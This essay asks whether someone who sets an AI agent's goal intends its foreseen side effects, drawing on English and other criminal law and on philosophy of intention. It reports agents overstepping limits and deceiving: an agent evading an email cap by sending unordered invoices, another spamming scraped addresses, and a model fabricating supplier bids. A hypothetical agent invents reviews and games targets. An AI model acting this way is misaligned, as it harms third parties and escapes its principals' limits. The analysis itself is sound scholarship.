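# Does a human who sets an AI agent's goal intend its foreseeable side effects?

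## What a person settles, and leaves open, when giving an AI agent a goal

Oblique intention is a legal category for results that a person does not aim at but foresees as virtually certain to follow from their actions. Criminal lawyers and moral philosophers have long disputed whether the person intends such results. Their standard examples involve people who carry out the act themselves, such as a doctor who gives a dose of painkiller that will also shorten the patient's life. AI agents complicate the question because a person sets the goal but the software works out how to reach it, and the person may learn of the steps only afterwards, or never. This raises the question of which steps, and which of their effects, the person intended.

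An AI agent is an AI system that pursues an objective over several steps and chooses some of those steps itself. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks this down into choosing a place, finding a room and buying travel within a budget, then makes the bookings through a web browser and obtains the boarding passes. The person decided to have a holiday but left the choice of airline to the agent.

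The objective is the goal as the agent receives it, and the specifier is the person or organisation that sets it. An objective can differ from what its specifier wanted, because people leave things out and often name a measure (profit, clicks, a test score) in place of the thing they care about.

### Developers and users as specifiers

Most agents have more than one specifier. The developer, the company that trains the underlying model, sets a training reward, which is a score for each attempt at a task that training uses to make high-scoring behaviour more common. A user sets an objective by writing a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language for one job. Often there is also a third party, which *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the operator. The operator builds and deploys the agent on a model that another company hosts, and controls the agent's standing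 instructions and tools. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, uses "developer" to mean the operator, not the company that trains the model.

The agent receives all these instructions together. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of the business that built the application, then the user's. A user may not know that the higher-ranking instructions exist.

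The developer and the user also have different knowledge, so they can foresee quite different things about the same task. The developer has seen how the model behaves across many tests but has never heard of the particular business that will use it. The user knows the business but may know almost nothing about what the training reward encouraged. A developer also cannot assume that a model will follow its written rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models depart from the company's rules. Training can accidentally teach conduct that conflicts with the rules, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave wrongly in a new situation.

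How much a user settles varies widely. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents each got $300, a computer, a bank account, 72 hours and the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The prompt specifies a quantity to maximize and a starting time. One agent, using Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered audits of software projects. When it reached its limit on outgoing email, it switched to invoices, because the payment company Stripe emails those to customers itself. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Another agent, using Grok 4.5, collected job seekers' addresses from a public hiring thread and sent them adverts for a CV-writing service. None of the seven agents received any money from customers.

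Other prompts are more detailed. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) describes a real café in Stockholm where the startup Andon Labs put an agent in charge of human baristas. The agent was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). It arranged electricity and internet, placed job adverts, and opened trade accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. Andon Labs had not listed these tasks, but it is hard to imagine anyone there objecting to them. *Project Vend* (Willison) quotes a fuller prompt, from a trial in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine in the company's office. That prompt told the agent to make a profit by stocking popular products bought from wholesalers, limited the size of its orders, and explained when the business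 would go bankrupt. The agent still had to pick the products and set the prices.

No prompt could list every step, and an agent that needed such a list would be of little use. OpenAI's rules call for the user and agent to agree beforehand on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user will accept, and the points at which the agent must stop and ask. Defaults cover what the user leaves unsaid. The model should assume that the user has the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person, and it may not deceive anyone or acquire resources unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises it. A user who knows these rules can fairly treat their own silence as a "no" to fraud, but can't rely on this completely, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow them. If a user has never heard of the rules, it is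 awkward to read either permission or prohibition into their silence.

### Goals, means and side effects

A goal is what someone acts to achieve. A means is a step they take because it helps them reach the goal. A side effect is a result of pursuing the goal that is neither the goal nor a means to it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) takes the example of a visit to the dentist from the legal literature. The patient's goal is to be free of toothache, the extraction is the means, and the pain is a side effect. The patient fully expects the pain, but the visit would go no worse without it, which is a useful test for telling a side effect from a means.

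OpenAI uses "side effect" more loosely, to include actions such as buying tickets or sending emails. If the agent's job is to book a trip, though, buying the ticket is a means to that goal.

An instrumental action is a means the agent selects for itself, such as the switch to invoices. Specification gaming is satisfying an objective as written without achieving what the specifier wanted, as real systems sometimes do. The Law Commission uses "reward hacking" for a wider class of cases, in which an AI system optimises an outcome in a way its developers did not intend. The invoices might fit that description, but they were not specification gaming, because any stranger who paid would have supplied exactly the money the prompt asked for.

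### Foreseen and foreseeable

Criminal law distinguishes more states of mind than the everyday word "intend" does. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have adapted, a person acts purposely when they consciously aim to cause a result, and knowingly when they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when they should be aware of such a risk, even if it never crossed their mind. The *Model Penal Code* defines "intentionally" as "purposely", so under it a person who merely knows that a side effect will follow has not intended it. English law, by contrast, lets a jury find intention where the defendant recognised a result as virtually certain.

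A result is foreseen if the person who set the goal expected it, and foreseeable if a reasonable person in their position could have expected it. People often confuse the two words.

Foreseeability is much easier to establish than intention. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that has passed every test and then, while cleaning, injures an infant for reasons that investigators cannot reconstruct. In negligence law, even a very small risk can count as reasonably foreseeable, and nobody needs to have been able to predict how the harm would happen. It is enough that a robot moving around the same rooms as a child might somehow hurt the child. (The makers may still escape liability if they took all reasonable precautions.) The Commission worries that, with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected". If so, almost any harm an agent does is foreseeable to the person who set it going, and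 a rule that treated foreseeable harm as intended would imply that the person intended almost all of it.

English law once came close to such a rule. In *DPP v Smith*, a murder case reported in 1961, the House of Lords held that a defendant intended a result if a reasonable person would have expected it as the natural consequence of the act. Ashton recounts that the law soon returned to a test of what the defendant personally foresaw, because the objective test blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

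Whether a specifier intends an agent's side effects depends heavily on whether the effects were merely foreseeable or actually foreseen. A specifier does not intend an effect merely because it was foreseeable. Ashton thinks that foreseeability might show negligence in an algorithm's owner or creator but might well fall short of the states of mind that the most serious crimes require. If the specifier did foresee the effect, the answer depends on how likely they thought it was. A specifier who foresaw only a risk may have been reckless, while one who foresaw the effect as practically certain had knowledge. The argument over oblique intention is about whether such knowledge amounts to intending the effect.

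In court, "foreseeable" and "foreseen" are harder to separate, because jurors cannot observe what a defendant was thinking. The more obvious a result was, the less they will believe a defendant who denies having foreseen it.

Whether someone foresaw a side effect also depends on how the effect is described. Bottleneck Labs started its seven agents after an earlier experiment with the same sort of directive had produced what the lab calls "fairly destructive behavior". The experimenters presumably expected trouble, but they may not have expected an agent to send invoices to strangers. They stopped the Qwen agent and voided its invoices once complaints about spam arrived.

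Chocron and colleagues define harm as unintentional whenever the operator does not seek it. In their example, an agent told to stop customers from cancelling discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. By their definition, the harm would be unintentional even if the operator had known all along that harassment would follow, provided the operator wanted only to retain customers. That may not matter in a paper about tracing agents to the accounts behind them, where the practical issue is whether the operator will try to hide. But as an account of intention, the definition assumes that foreseen harm is unintended if it is not sought, which defenders of oblique intention deny.

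### The shop

Suppose the owner of a small shop tells an agent to raise this quarter's profit and gives it control of prices, advertising and customer messages. The owner is honest and busy, and adds nothing about methods. The quarter's profit goes up, and four other things happen:

- (a) A rival shop loses sales.
- (b) The agent invents customer reviews.
- (c) The agent books next quarter's orders early, so this quarter's figure rises and the business gains nothing.
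- (d) The agent opens advertising accounts in the owner's name to secure more budget.

Some of the evidence is more extreme than this example. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a simulation in which an agent runs a vending business for a year, handling prices, orders and supplier negotiations, and is scored only on the money it has at the end. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in the simulation, and that along the way it fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

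| Outcome | Specified? | Foreseen by the owner? | Useful to the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Rival loses sales | No | Yes, as near-certain if the plan works | No: the rival's loss adds nothing to the shop's profit |
| (b) Invented reviews | No | No, though arguably foreseeable | Yes: reviews bring in buyers |
| (c) Orders booked early | Not as a step, but it meets the wording | No, though foreseeable to anyone who has worked to a quarterly target | It raises the figure and does nothing for the business |
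| (d) New advertising accounts | No, unless control of advertising includes it | No, and perhaps less foreseeable than (b) | Yes, at one remove: budget pays for adverts, and adverts bring in buyers |

Several of these entries are debatable. When a customer crosses the street, the shop's gain and the rival's loss seem to be one event described in two ways, so calling the gain useful and the loss a mere by-product requires some argument. The accounts in (d) resemble the ones the Stockholm agent opened with its wholesalers. If they differ, it may be because the owner had set a budget as a limit and the agent found a way around it.

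The third column is an assumption about one owner's state of mind. An owner who had read about the invoices and the spam before writing the prompt might well have foreseen (b), or something like it. Such reports also make (b) more foreseeable for every shop owner, even those who never read them. An owner who had instead read OpenAI's ban on deception would have had some reason to expect no fake reviews.

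Much of that column could be reversed for the developer, the company that trained the model. The developer has never heard of the rival and expected nothing in particular to happen to it. But if the developer's own tests had found fabricated evidence or agents exceeding their budgets, it would have foreseen (b) and (d), at least in general terms, better than the owner did.

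## When criminal law treats a foreseen result as intended

The English philosopher and law reformer Jeremy Bentham divided intentional consequences into two kinds in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A consequence is directly intentional when the prospect of it was "one of the links in the chain of causes" that led the person to act. It is obliquely intentional when it was "in contemplation, and appeared likely to ensue", but the prospect of it did nothing to move the person to act, as with the shop owner who expects a rival to lose sales.

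Direct intention in this sense covers both goals and means. Bentham's example is the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while out hunting. If Tyrrel killed the king out of hatred, the death was the goal. If he did it to plunder the body, the death was a means, and Bentham still counts it as directly intentional. Suppose instead that Tyrrel aimed at a stag and did not want to hurt the king, but saw that his arrow was as likely to kill one as the other, and shot anyway. Bentham says Tyrrel then killed the king with oblique intention.

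Bentham's oblique intention requires little foresight. In his example, Tyrrel thought he was no more likely to kill the king than the stag, and a modern English lawyer would call him reckless. English lawyers kept the word "oblique" but narrowed the category to results that the person foresees as almost certain. The courts reached this narrower definition after nearly forty years of murder appeals.

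### From the reasonable person to virtual certainty

Murder in England requires intent to kill or cause really serious injury, and carries a mandatory life sentence. Other unlawful killings are mostly manslaughter, for which the judge chooses the sentence. Many of the leading cases on intention therefore involve defendants who admit causing a death but deny that they meant to.

In *DPP v Smith*, a driver with stolen goods in his car accelerated away from a police constable, who clung to the side until he fell in front of another car and was killed. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, judged the driver by what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed that part of the decision in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. Since then, a jury need not conclude that someone intended or foresaw a result merely because it was the natural and probable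 consequence of their actions. It must decide from all the evidence whether the defendant actually intended or foresaw it.

Section 8 did not settle how much actual foresight would be enough. In *R v Hyam*, a woman set fire to the house of her rival in love, and two children died. She said she had only wanted to frighten their mother. The trial judge told the jury it was enough if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. The House of Lords upheld her murder conviction by three to two, but each judge in the majority gave a different reason.

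The House of Lords returned to the question in *R v Moloney* (1985). A soldier and his stepfather, who were fond of each other and very drunk, held a contest to see who could load a shotgun faster. The soldier won, his stepfather dared him to pull the trigger, and he did, killing him. He said he had not aimed the gun and had not thought he might hurt anyone. The court replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Bridge, who gave the main judgment, held that foreseeing a probable result is not the same as intending it, but is evidence from which a jury may, but need not, infer intention.

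Lord Bridge's best-known example is hard to reconcile with that. A man at a London airport boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester. He only wants to escape his pursuers, and Manchester is the last place he wants to be. Lord Bridge says the man clearly intends to go there because his arrival is "a moral certainty", even though engine trouble might divert the plane to Luton. Foresight seems to be more than evidence here, since a jury would have nothing further to work out about the man's state of mind.

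Lord Bridge also suggested that, in the rare cases where jurors needed help, judges should ask them whether death was a "natural consequence" of the act and whether the defendant had foreseen it as one. In *R v Hancock and Shankland*, two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge onto a road along which a taxi was taking another miner to work, and the block killed the taxi driver. The miners said that they had meant to block the road and frighten the passenger, but a jury that had been asked Lord Bridge's questions convicted them of murder. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. Within a year of Lord Bridge's suggestion, the House of Lords agreed that the questions were misleading because they did not mention probability. Lord Scarman explained that the more probable a result is, the more likely it is that the defendant foresaw it and, if he foresaw it, that he intended it,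 but he declined to name a threshold.

The Court of Appeal set a threshold later in 1986, in *R v Nedrick*. The defendant had poured paraffin through the front door of a house and set it alight, killing a child. The facts were very close to those of *Hyam*, but Lord Lane held that high probability was not enough. The jury had to be sure that the defendant recognised death or serious injury as virtually certain.

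The House of Lords confirmed this in *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child, so the issue was whether he had nevertheless intended serious harm. The trial judge first gave the jury a test of virtual certainty, but the next day he told them that they could convict if Woollin must have realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. They convicted him of murder. Lord Steyn said the judge had "blurred the line between intention and recklessness", and the House of Lords quashed the conviction and substituted manslaughter.

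Under the direction that the court approved, jurors are "not entitled to find the necessary intention" unless they feel sure that the defendant's actions made death or serious injury "a virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)" and that the defendant appreciated this. A defendant who fails to notice an obvious danger does not meet this test, nor does one who wrongly believes that an unlikely death is certain.

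Lord Steyn accepted that the test would let some dangerous people escape a murder conviction. Lord Bridge had imagined a terrorist who plants a bomb, gives a warning so that the public can leave, and knows that a disposal team will almost certainly come. If the bomb kills a member of the team, the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as a virtual certainty. Lord Steyn thought a manslaughter conviction would be adequate in such a case, since the judge can still impose a life sentence. He also warned that "intent" need not mean exactly the same thing throughout the criminal law, so the test strictly applies only to murder.

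### Definition or permission

Lawyers still disagree about what *Woollin* decided. Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which looks like a definition. On that reading, jurors who are sure of both parts of the test have already found intention. But the direction only bars jurors from finding intention when the test is not met, so it can also be read as allowing, rather than requiring, them to find it when the test is met. Jurors could then be sure that the defendant knew the victim would die and still decide that he did not intend the death.

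Lord Steyn changed "infer" to "find" in Lord Lane's direction to make it clearer. To infer intention from foresight is to treat foresight as evidence of intention, and so as separate from it. "Find" is compatible with the two being separate or the same, so the change did not settle the matter.

The Court of Appeal chose the permissive reading in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003). The defendants threw a young man from a bridge into a river after he had told them he could not swim, and he drowned. The trial judge told the jury to find intention if the defendants had appreciated that death was virtually certain. According to a case summary from the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the appeal judges held that this went too far, because *Woollin* had not laid down a rule of substantive law. They upheld the murder convictions anyway. On those facts, a jury that was sure the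 defendants knew he would drown would almost certainly have found that they intended his death.

The permissive reading also appears in the Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025), which gives the example of someone who pushes a person off a high cliff without intending, in the everyday sense, to kill them. In 2006 the Commission had recommended putting the rule into statute, again saying only that a jury "may" find intention. It called this discretion "the price of avoiding complexity". The legal scholars Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth objected that the proposal gives jurors no guidance on when not to find intention. Tadros would have preferred to define intention narrowly and list the other states of mind that are enough for murder.

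The jury's discretion has some merit. In *R v Steane* (1947), a British actor living in wartime Germany had read broadcasts for the Nazis after threats to his family, and was convicted of doing acts likely to assist the enemy, with intent to assist. He almost certainly knew the broadcasts would be of some use to Germany, yet the appeal court quashed his conviction. If foresight of a certain result were intention, he would have needed a separate defence, such as duress. But the discretion also allows two juries to agree on everything a defendant knew and wanted and still lawfully reach different verdicts. It is hard to see what further fact about the defendant's mind could explain the difference. The permissive reading has better support in English legal authority, but it does little to explain what intention is, which is a separate philosophical dispute.

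The distinction could soon matter more. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) proposes dividing murder into a first degree, for killers who intended to kill, and a second degree, for those who intended serious injury. Only the first would carry the mandatory life sentence. If someone foresaw a death as virtually certain, which offence they had committed could then depend on whether they "intended to kill". The summary contains no new definition of intention. The consultation closed in September, and the Commission expects its final report in 2028, according to its project page, *Law of homicide* (2026).

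The same summary describes a change in the law on people who help others commit crimes. If one person helped another rob a bank and the robber killed a guard, courts used to convict the helper of murder if he had foreseen that the robber might kill. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court ruled that this was a mistake. The helper must intend the second crime, and foresight is only evidence that he did. This is the closest English murder law comes to delegation, but the rule does not carry over directly to AI agents because an AI agent cannot itself be guilty of a crime.

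### Knowledge and acceptance in other legal systems

The *Model Penal Code* largely avoids the English argument by giving purpose and knowledge separate names. Either is enough for murder, so a court does not have to decide whether someone who knew that the victim would die also "intended" the death. The difference matters where the Code requires purpose. A shopkeeper who sells a tool knowing that the buyer will use it in a burglary is an accomplice only if the shopkeeper's purpose is to promote or facilitate the burglary.

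The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, by contrast includes knowledge in its definition of intent. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". This definition does not allow the kind of discretion that English jurors have. Its wording seems a little looser than "virtual certainty", but the court's appeal judges treated the two as equivalent in 2014, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga.

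German and South African courts go further and recognise *dolus eventualis*, a form of intention that applies when a person sees that a result is possible, accepts it, and goes ahead. The result need not be likely or welcome. In a German case from 1955, two men who planned to rob an acquaintance thought of throttling him with a leather belt, but rejected the idea because it might kill him. They tried to stun him with a sandbag instead. When that failed, they used the belt, and he died. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that they had killed him intentionally, although they would much rather he had lived.

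It is hard to tell whether someone accepted a foreseen result or wrongly trusted that it would not happen. In *S v Humphreys* (2013), a South African minibus driver taking children to school overtook a queue of cars at a railway crossing and drove past the lowered barrier. A train hit the minibus and killed ten children. The Supreme Court of Appeal agreed that he must have foreseen that people could die. But the judges concluded that he had thought he would make it, because he had crossed safely in the same way before and would probably have died too in a collision. They replaced his murder convictions with convictions for culpable homicide, the South African counterpart of manslaughter. An English court would not need to examine his attitude in this way to decide whether he intended the deaths, because he had not foreseen them as virtually certain.

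### The bomb on the insured aircraft

A standard example shows how these rules differ. A man insures some cargo, puts it on an aircraft, and hides a time bomb in it that will explode in flight. He wants the insurance money and would be glad if the crew survived, but he knows they won't.

The man's goal is the insurance money, and destroying the cargo is his means. The deaths are a side effect, because his claim would succeed just as well if everyone on board lived. Bentham would call the deaths obliquely intentional. An English jury may find that the man intended them, and on the stricter reading of *Woollin* it must find this. Under the *Model Penal Code* he kills knowingly, and he also meets the Article 30 definition of intent. A German court would not need *dolus eventualis*, since German law treats certain knowledge of a result as a stronger form of intention.

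Now suppose the man has bought a cheap timer and knows it works only three times in ten. It happens to work, and the crew die. Their deaths were only 30% likely when he planted the bomb, which is far from virtually certain. The prosecution cannot obviously rely on the words "barring some unforeseen intervention", because he foresaw that the timer might fail. Read literally, the *Woollin* test would probably make him guilty only of manslaughter, even though it would make him guilty of murder if he had bought a better timer.

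This can't be right, or at least it fits badly with how the law treats direct intention. A poor marksman who shoots at an enemy to kill him intends the death, however likely he is to miss. It would be odd if a low chance of success excused someone whose plan cannot work without causing a death, when it does not excuse someone who wants one.

The Law Commission proposed a wording in 1993 that deals with this. A person would intend a result if it was their purpose to cause it, or if they knew that, in the ordinary course of events, it would follow "if he were to succeed in his purpose" of causing something else. Under this wording, the bomber intends the crew's deaths even if his timer is unreliable, because he knows they will die if he succeeds in destroying his cargo in flight.

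The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent. Suppose that an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task, that a certain harm accompanies every success, and that the harm never occurs otherwise. The overall probability of harm is the chance of success times the chance of harm given success, plus the chance of failure times the chance of harm given failure:

P(harm) = (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.3

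The harm is 30% likely when the specifier starts the agent, but certain if the agent does what the specifier wants. A second agent always succeeds and causes the harm in 30% of its successes. The overall probability of harm is the same, but this specifier usually gets what they want without the harm. A third agent succeeds only 1% of the time and causes the harm whenever it fails.

| Agent, as the specifier understands it | Overall chance of harm | Chance of harm if the agent succeeds | Could be intended under *Woollin*? | Intended under the 1993 wording? |
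|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 30% of the time; harm with every success | 30% | 100% | No | Yes |
| Always succeeds; harm in 30% of successes | 30% | 30% | No | No |
| Succeeds 1% of the time; harm with every failure | 99% | 0% | Probably | No |

The "probably" is there because English judges have never set a numerical threshold for virtual certainty. Lord Bridge thought nobody could define degrees of probability precisely for this purpose.

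The third row shows that the 1993 wording is not simply broader than the *Woollin* test. The third agent resembles a surgeon who attempts an operation knowing that 99 patients in 100 die on the table. The death is very nearly certain, but if the surgeon succeeds, the patient lives. Few people would say that the surgeon intends to kill the patient, and under the 1993 wording the surgeon does not.

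### The father in the burning house

Suppose a father and his small child are trapped on an upper floor of a burning house. The child will certainly die in the fire, so the father throws the child out of the window, knowing that the fall is almost certain to be fatal too. The child dies. This satisfies both parts of the *Woollin* test, so if the test defines intention, the father intended to kill his child. The criminal lawyer J. C. Smith argued for an exception in cases of this kind, under which a person should not be taken to intend a result that it was their purpose to avoid.

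The exception does not help the bomber. He regrets the deaths, but nothing he did was an attempt to prevent them.

The father does not seem to need the exception under the 1993 wording. His purpose seems to be to save the child's life, since he would not have thrown a child he thought was already dead, and if he succeeds, the child does not die. He would need the exception if his purpose were described as getting the child out of the fire, because he would succeed as soon as the child left the window, and death would still be almost certain.

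The father may know that the fall will break both of the child's legs even if the child lives. Serious injury is then certain if his plan succeeds, so he intends it under the 1993 wording, and in English law that intention is enough for murder if the child dies. Smith's exception may not cover the injury either, since the father was trying to prevent a death and accepted the broken legs in order to do so. It seems more natural to say that he did intend, at least obliquely, to injure the child, but was justified. A defence such as necessity would then have to protect him, and the definition of intention would not need to change.

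### The rival's lost sales

In outcome (a) of the shop example, the owner expects the rival to lose sales if the agent's plan works. If the owner is also confident that the plan will work, the lost sales are virtually certain and the owner knows it. *Woollin* is about murder, but if its test applied here, the owner would obliquely intend the loss. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the owner causes the loss knowingly, and Article 30's definition of intent would also cover it.

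An honest owner may be much less confident, since none of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents took any money from customers. If the owner gives the agent a 30% chance of raising profit by winning over the rival's customers, the rival's loss is no longer virtually certain, and the owner does not intend it on a literal reading of *Woollin*. The owner still intends it under the 1993 wording, because the rival loses sales whenever the plan succeeds. The same is true under *dolus eventualis* if the owner has thought about the rival and carried on regardless. Smith's exception does not apply, because the owner was not trying to protect the rival's sales.

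The 1993 wording gives the more sensible result here, because it would be strange if the owner intended to take the rival's customers when using a good agent but not when using a bad one. The 1993 wording also fits the suspicion that the shop's gain and the rival's loss are one event under two descriptions. Lord Nicholls took a similar view of civil claims for economic loss in *OBG v Allan* (2007), saying that a defendant who knows he cannot make his gain without causing the claimant's loss intends that loss too.

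None of this makes the owner a wrongdoer, because taking sales from a competitor is not a legal wrong. In *Mogul Steamship v McGregor, Gow* (1892), a group of shipping companies cut their rates to drive a rival out of the China tea trade. The House of Lords still held that the rival had no claim, because the companies had used no unlawful means. Competition law now restricts what cartels and dominant firms may do, but a small shop that wins customers with better prices does nothing unlawful, even if it intends its rival to lose sales.

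## Whether a foreseen side effect is ever intended: the philosophical dispute

A legislature can define intention to include foresight so that courts convict people like the bomber of the insured aircraft. That decision about punishment leaves open whether someone who expects a result and goes ahead has the same attitude to it as someone who acts to bring it about. Philosophers disagree about this, partly because they disagree about what intentions do, and partly because they want to use the word "intention" to decide who is to blame.

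### Sidgwick's definition and Anscombe's objection

The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, thought it best "for purposes of exact moral or jural discussion" to count people as intending every consequence that they foresee as certain or probable. He knew that in ordinary speech, we usually say people intend only the consequences they want. But he argued that people can't escape responsibility for a bad consequence they foresaw by pleading that they had no desire for it, either for its own sake or as a means. In his view, such unwanted consequences are "clearly chosen or willed by us" along with the ones we want.

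This is partly right. The dental patient with toothache can't choose a painless extraction, because none is available. The patient chooses the extraction and the pain together, and it would be odd to complain afterwards that the pain wasn't part of the choice.

The definition is broader than the English test of virtual certainty because it includes results that are only probable. But it covers only what the person actually foresaw, so an effect that was merely foreseeable does not count as intended.

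Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote one of the founding works of the modern philosophy of intention, thought the definition obviously wrong. She worried more about the accompanying view that a person is equally responsible for a bad effect whether they intended it or only foresaw it. *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* quotes her remark that Sidgwick "made this important move on behalf of everybody", meaning that he did not tie it to any particular moral theory.

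Anscombe's example is a man responsible for supporting a child. It would be wrong of him to stop because he was tired of paying, or because he wanted to put pressure on somebody else. Now suppose he must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, where he will be unable to support the child. If he is just as responsible for the child's loss as if he had stopped for one of those reasons, he has to weigh the disgraceful act against deliberately abandoning a child, and he may well conclude that the disgraceful act is the lesser evil. Anscombe thinks this reasoning corrupts him. She also thinks it makes excuses too easy, because if only expected consequences count, a person can do something dreadful and then plead that they did not foresee how it would turn out.

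Sidgwick could reply that the man may still choose prison, provided that the disgraceful act is worse than leaving the child without support. Anscombe objects that he should not have to weigh the two. They disagree seriously about responsibility, but someone could side with either of them without learning much about what the man in prison intends.

### Bratman's two bombers

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), starts from the fact that people intend things in advance, such as starting the car later today. He argues that intentions are parts of plans, and that we can recognise them by how they shape what a person thinks and does next. His best-known example, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints from a later book, compares two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school in order to kill the children, terrorise the population and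 so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next to a school. He knows the bombs will kill the children and has worried about it a lot, but has decided that the military gain outweighs this harm.

Both pilots expect the children to die. Bratman finds three differences between them:

- *Reasoning about means.* Someone who intends a result has to work out how to achieve it. Terror Bomber must think about which bombs will kill the children and when the school will be full. Strategic Bomber only has to work out how to destroy the plant.
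- *Ruling out other plans.* Suppose each pilot is also considering a troop movement that would be useful in itself but would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber can't adopt it without giving up his plan. Strategic Bomber can adopt it at once, and need only stop believing that the children will die.
- *Guiding effort.* If Terror Bomber learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another building, he changes course to follow them. Strategic Bomber keeps flying towards the plant.

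Even if Terror Bomber deeply regrets killing the children and Strategic Bomber does not care about them at all, the two would still behave differently if circumstances changed. This seems to be the best argument against Sidgwick's definition, because using "intended" for both the effects people aim at and those they merely foresee would hide a difference that helps to predict what they do.

In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Ezio Di Nucci objects that the example leaves out some facts about the pilots' psychologies and the worlds they live in. If killing children would weaken the enemy in one pilot's world but not in the other's, we may be reacting to that difference. This is a good objection to using the pilots to show that intention makes a moral difference. It is a weaker objection to the point about planning, since the three differences would remain even if the two missions were otherwise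 the same.

It is still hard to see how Strategic Bomber could fail to intend the deaths, since he considered them and decided to go ahead. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, presents this as a conflict between three plausible claims that cannot all be true. The first is that a rational person can foresee an important side effect without intending it. The second is that a rational person who has weighed a side effect decides to bring it about along with the rest of the plan. The third is that people intend whatever they decide to do.

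The philosopher Gilbert Harman rejected the claim about deciding. He thought it more efficient to decide only on an end and the means to it, and to keep track of side effects as beliefs. Rozeboom responds with the example of a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview, but treats leaving the child at school as something he merely predicts. Rozeboom argues that the father hasn't really made up his mind, because he hasn't yet accepted leaving his child at school, which is what made the choice difficult.

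Rozeboom accepts that people decide on the foreseen costs of what they choose, but denies that they intend everything they decide. A decision has to cover the costs because it ends deliberation, while an intention guides what the person does afterwards and can leave the costs out. Bratman had already given much the same answer, adding that people often have standing policies, such as not aiming at children's deaths, which keep those deaths out of their intentions. Rozeboom points out that this would not help with a pilot who had no such policy. He proposes instead that people attach a purpose to each option while they are still considering it. A woman wondering whether to ask for a day off is already thinking of it as a way to watch her son march in a parade. She may notice that her request would also distract her boss from a colleague's poor work, and even welcome this, without making it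 her purpose.

If that is right, Sidgwick was correct that we choose the side effects we foresee, but it does not follow that we intend them.

### The test of failure, and acting "intentionally"

The legal philosopher R. A. Duff gives a simpler test in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), close to the one by which the dental patient's pain was a side effect. By his test, a person intends an effect if it is at least part of their reason for acting. If an intended effect does not occur, the action has at least partly failed.

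His main example is Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his Fenian friends and killed twelve people living nearby. Barrett wanted a hole in the wall. His plan would have gone just as well if nobody had died, so he did not intend the deaths, even if he was certain they would happen. Duff says the same about Lord Bridge's traveller on the plane to Manchester. If the plane lands at Luton, the man has still escaped from London, so he never intended to go to Manchester.

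It would be outrageous if Barrett could say that he had not killed anyone intentionally, and Duff agrees that he killed his victims intentionally. Duff thinks lawyers and philosophers have failed to distinguish intending a result from bringing it about intentionally, which covers more cases. In his view, Barrett did not intend to cause death, but he is fully answerable for the deaths because he intended to explode the bomb even though it would cause them.

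Bratman gives a different argument that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand. The player wants to hit either target, and knows that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both. He tries for both and hits one. He surely hits it intentionally, since he was trying to and it took skill. But if he intended to hit that target, he must equally have intended to hit the other, and then he had two intentions that he knew could not both succeed. That would be irrational, but his strategy is not. Bratman concludes that the player did not intend to hit either target.

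This leaves the question of which foreseen side effects a person brings about intentionally. On Duff's account, it is not all of them. Someone who walks across a snowy lawn knows that they will leave footprints, but it would be strange to say that they mark the snow intentionally. One explanation is that the remark is true but not worth making. Duff disagrees. He thinks that to call an act intentional is to hold the person answerable for it, and there is nothing to answer for unless there was some reason to leave the snow alone. If the owner had wanted the lawn kept smooth for a photograph, the walker would have marked it intentionally, with exactly the same thoughts about the snow. (The walker need not even agree that the photograph matters.)

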